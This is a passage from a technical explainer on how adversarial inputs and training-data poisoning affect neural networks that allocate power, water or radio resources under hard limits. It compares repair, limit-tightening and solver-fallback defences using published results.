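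The software can avoid this by repeating the repair until the violation is small enough. In this example, reducing a 1-megawatt violation to below 0.001 megawatts takes 31 rounds, and reducing a 15-megawatt violation takes 44. The attacker can then only cause a delay, which is modest if the repair converges this steadily.

### When the enforced limit is itself false

In the earlier water example, 1 megalitre of the shortage came from the network's error and 10 from the false report. A repair layer that requires supply to cover reported demand removes only the 1 megalitre caused by the network's error.

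The same is true of the problems used to test Πnet. Their equations have the form Ay = x, where x is the network's input. If an attacker replaces x with x′, the layer makes the allocation satisfy Ay = x′ exactly, so the allocation violates the true equations by x′ − x. All the published violation figures for these tests assume a correct x.

A false report can also leave no feasible allocation. Suppose two towns share a supply of 10 units and the attacker makes each appear to need at least 6. No allocation meets both requirements, so there is nothing to project onto. Grontas and colleagues assume that a feasible allocation always exists, and they generated their test problems so that one does. Wong and colleagues showed that an attacker can search for inputs that create such contradictions inside an optimisation layer.

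The result then depends on which limits the repair puts first. Πnet's output always satisfies the equations, so if a grid operator made "supply equals demand" one of them, the plan could meet a falsely high demand by running a generator above its rating. If the software instead kept every generator within its range, supply would fall short of the reported demand, which might be harmless because the demand isn't real. A designer therefore has to decide in advance which limits take priority, and the controller should check the repaired allocation against every limit.

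### Attacks on designs that enforce limits

*Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025) compared three designs on a direct-current power-flow problem with 200 nodes. The first used only a training penalty for violations, and the second was DC3. In the third, LOOP-LC, the network chooses a point inside a cube, and a formula then stretches or shrinks the cube to fit the feasible region, so every point in the cube corresponds to a feasible allocation.

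The researchers used data poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training data instead of the reports sent to the trained network. They changed the demand figures in 200 training cases by up to 75 per cent each, in the direction that most increased the network's error. The violation in the table is the average distance from the feasible region. The paper gives no unit for this distance.

| Design | Violation, no attack | Violation, attack | Extra cost, no attack | Extra cost, attack |
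|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 0.06 | 30.0 | 11% | 220% |
| DC3 | 0.10 | 33.3 | 1.7% | 277% |
| LOOP-LC | 0 | 0 | 3.8% | 11% |

LOOP-LC never broke a limit, but its extra cost almost tripled. DC3 ended further outside the limits than the design with no repair. It takes ten correction steps on problems of this type, which is evidently too few when the starting point is so far away. Agah and colleagues suggest that more steps might help but would take longer and could raise the cost further. The repairs already took most of the computing time. Without an attack, LOOP-LC and DC3 took 70 to 81 milliseconds, compared with 0.17 milliseconds for the penalty design.

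Enforcement does well in these results partly because the attack poisoned the training data. That changes the network's parameters but not the limits in the repair step, which still uses the demand reported on the day. If that figure is correct, LOOP-LC meets the true demand however badly the network was trained. The repair wouldn't stop an attacker who falsified the day's demand, but this experiment didn't test that. Agah and colleagues also chose changes of 75 per cent, far larger than those in most other experiments, to show how much damage was possible.

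*Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* used a gradient attack on the input of a network with a different design for grid allocation. One layer keeps each generator within its range, and another adjusts the outputs until total supply equals total demand. Since the attack couldn't break either limit, it searched for the demand at which the network's allocation cost the most compared with the best allocation. The network always received the true demand.

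On a grid with 300 nodes, the attacker could change each customer's demand by up to 5 per cent. In 4.5 seconds, the attack found a case where the allocation cost about $545,000 more than necessary. An exact method took a minute to prove that the worst case was $546,000. When total demand could also move by 5 per cent, the attack found a case with 88 per cent of the worst possible extra cost, which the exact method took almost three hours to establish. On a grid with 1,354 nodes, the attack found an extra cost of $571,000 in under 90 seconds, more than the exact method found on its own in six hours.

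Part of this extra cost may come from overloaded lines. A design's feasibility guarantee covers only the limits that its designer chose to enforce, and this design charges for each unit of line overload instead of enforcing line limits. An allocation that overloads a line therefore still counts as feasible. Separating fuel costs from overload charges would show how much of the increase came from exceeding line limits.

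Large losses of this kind seem to be common. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, cite earlier research on networks whose allocations on average cost under 1 per cent more than optimal ones, but over 100 per cent more in the worst case. They conclude that such networks aren't immune to adversarial attacks.

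The Πnet test problems came from the same random generator as its training problems, and the *HardNet++* demonstration used simulated control. Tests like these show that a repair works on ordinary data, but they do not measure how bad an allocation an attacker could cause.

### Tightening the limits

For a fixed cap, preventive learning, Zhao and colleagues' method of tightening the limits during training, is less effective than rescaling. In the four-input example, an attacker with ε = 0.2 can raise the total by 0.30, so the network would have to allocate at most 9.7 units to stay within the cap of 10. Users would lose 3 per cent of the resource every day, whereas with rescaling they lose 1 per cent, and only when the attack occurs.

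Training on answers computed with tighter limits also doesn't, by itself, guarantee that outputs stay within the real ones. On the 118-node grid that Venzke and colleagues studied, the proved worst-case violation of the generator limits was 23.5 per cent of the grid's maximum demand. No operator could leave that much capacity unused to cover it.

Tightening is more useful inside the repair step, where it works like a planner's reserve against a false forecast. If an attacker can change the reported demand x′ by at most ε, the software can require

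supply ≥ x′ + ε

The true demand can't be more than x′ + ε, so this supply is always enough. The repair step guarantees this for any network output. If the attacker can lower the town's reported demand from 100 to 90 megalitres, ε is 10 and the utility supplies at least 100. On a day without an attack, the report is 100 and the utility has to supply 110, so it pays for 10 megalitres of spare supply.

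The required reserve grows with the number of reports an attacker can alter. If the town's demand is the sum of 100 meter readings, and the attacker can lower each by 0.1 megalitres, the reserve has to be 10 megalitres. If the utility secures 80 of the meters, the reserve can be 2 megalitres. Without secured meters, a utility that can pump at most 105 megalitres couldn't meet the tighter limit, although it could meet the true demand of 100.

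The same approach can correct for unfinished repairs. If the repair can exceed a limit of 10 units by up to 0.001, setting the cap in the software to 9.999 keeps the actual total within 10 and gives up only 0.01% of the capacity.

### Calling the solver when a check fails

Instead of repairing a bad output, the system can discard it and run a conventional solver. This gives a better allocation than rescaling but takes longer. In tests by Liu and Yang, their network took 15.48 milliseconds to allocate a base station's transmissions, while the conventional algorithm took 5,498 milliseconds on the same processor, which is too slow for a base station that has to respond to changing radio channels.

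An attacker can also cause these delays deliberately. If the base stations that Manoj and colleagues studied ran the solver after every breach of the cap, an attack with a 96 per cent violation rate would send 96 per cent of cases to the solver, and the network would save almost no time. Falling back on an equal split avoids the delay, but an attacker who can trigger the fallback at will can keep the phones on a poor allocation.

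Fallback is more practical when no single case is urgent. Klamkin and colleagues designed theirs for planning studies, which may involve tens of thousands of grid cases. It also checks how good each allocation is. One network proposes an allocation, and a second proposes a solution to the dual problem, a companion problem whose every feasible solution gives a lower bound on the best possible cost:

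lower bound ≤ best cost ≤ cost of the proposed allocation

If the proposed allocation costs $102,000 and the lower bound is $101,000, the allocation can't be more than 1 per cent above the lowest possible cost. The system accepts it if the operator's tolerance is 1 per cent. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, the system runs the solver. The system can compute the gap without the solver because both networks have repair steps that make their outputs feasible.

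On a model of the European grid with 9,241 nodes, this system was up to 925 times as fast as a conventional solver with a tolerance of 1 per cent, and over 1,000 times as fast with a tolerance of 2 per cent. These figures imply that fallbacks were rare. If a fraction q of cases goes to the solver and these take as long as the others, then

speed-up ≤ 1/q

so a speed-up of 925 means that no more than about one case in 925 needed the solver.

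The tolerance on cost holds for every input, including attacked ones, but the speed-up doesn't. An attacker who forced a tenth of the cases to the solver would reduce the speed-up to at most a factor of 10. They could make the proposed allocation worse, or attack only the second network so that its lower bound is too low. A good allocation then looks poor, and the system runs the solver unnecessarily.

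This check would catch many quality attacks that a cap misses, such as the change from 5 and 5 units to 9 and 1, if the cost function reflects the harm to the second user. But both bounds use the reported state, so if an attacker falsifies the demand, the system can certify an allocation as nearly optimal for a demand that doesn't exist.

Another option is to run the solver every time, using the network's answer as its starting point. The solver then checks and improves every allocation, so an attacker can't get a bad allocation accepted for the reported state. Klamkin and colleagues cite speed-ups of 2 to 25 times for this approach, far less than their own system achieves. An attacker could still slow the solver down by giving it a bad starting point, but the operator can limit the delay by also running the solver from its usual starting point and using whichever answer comes first.
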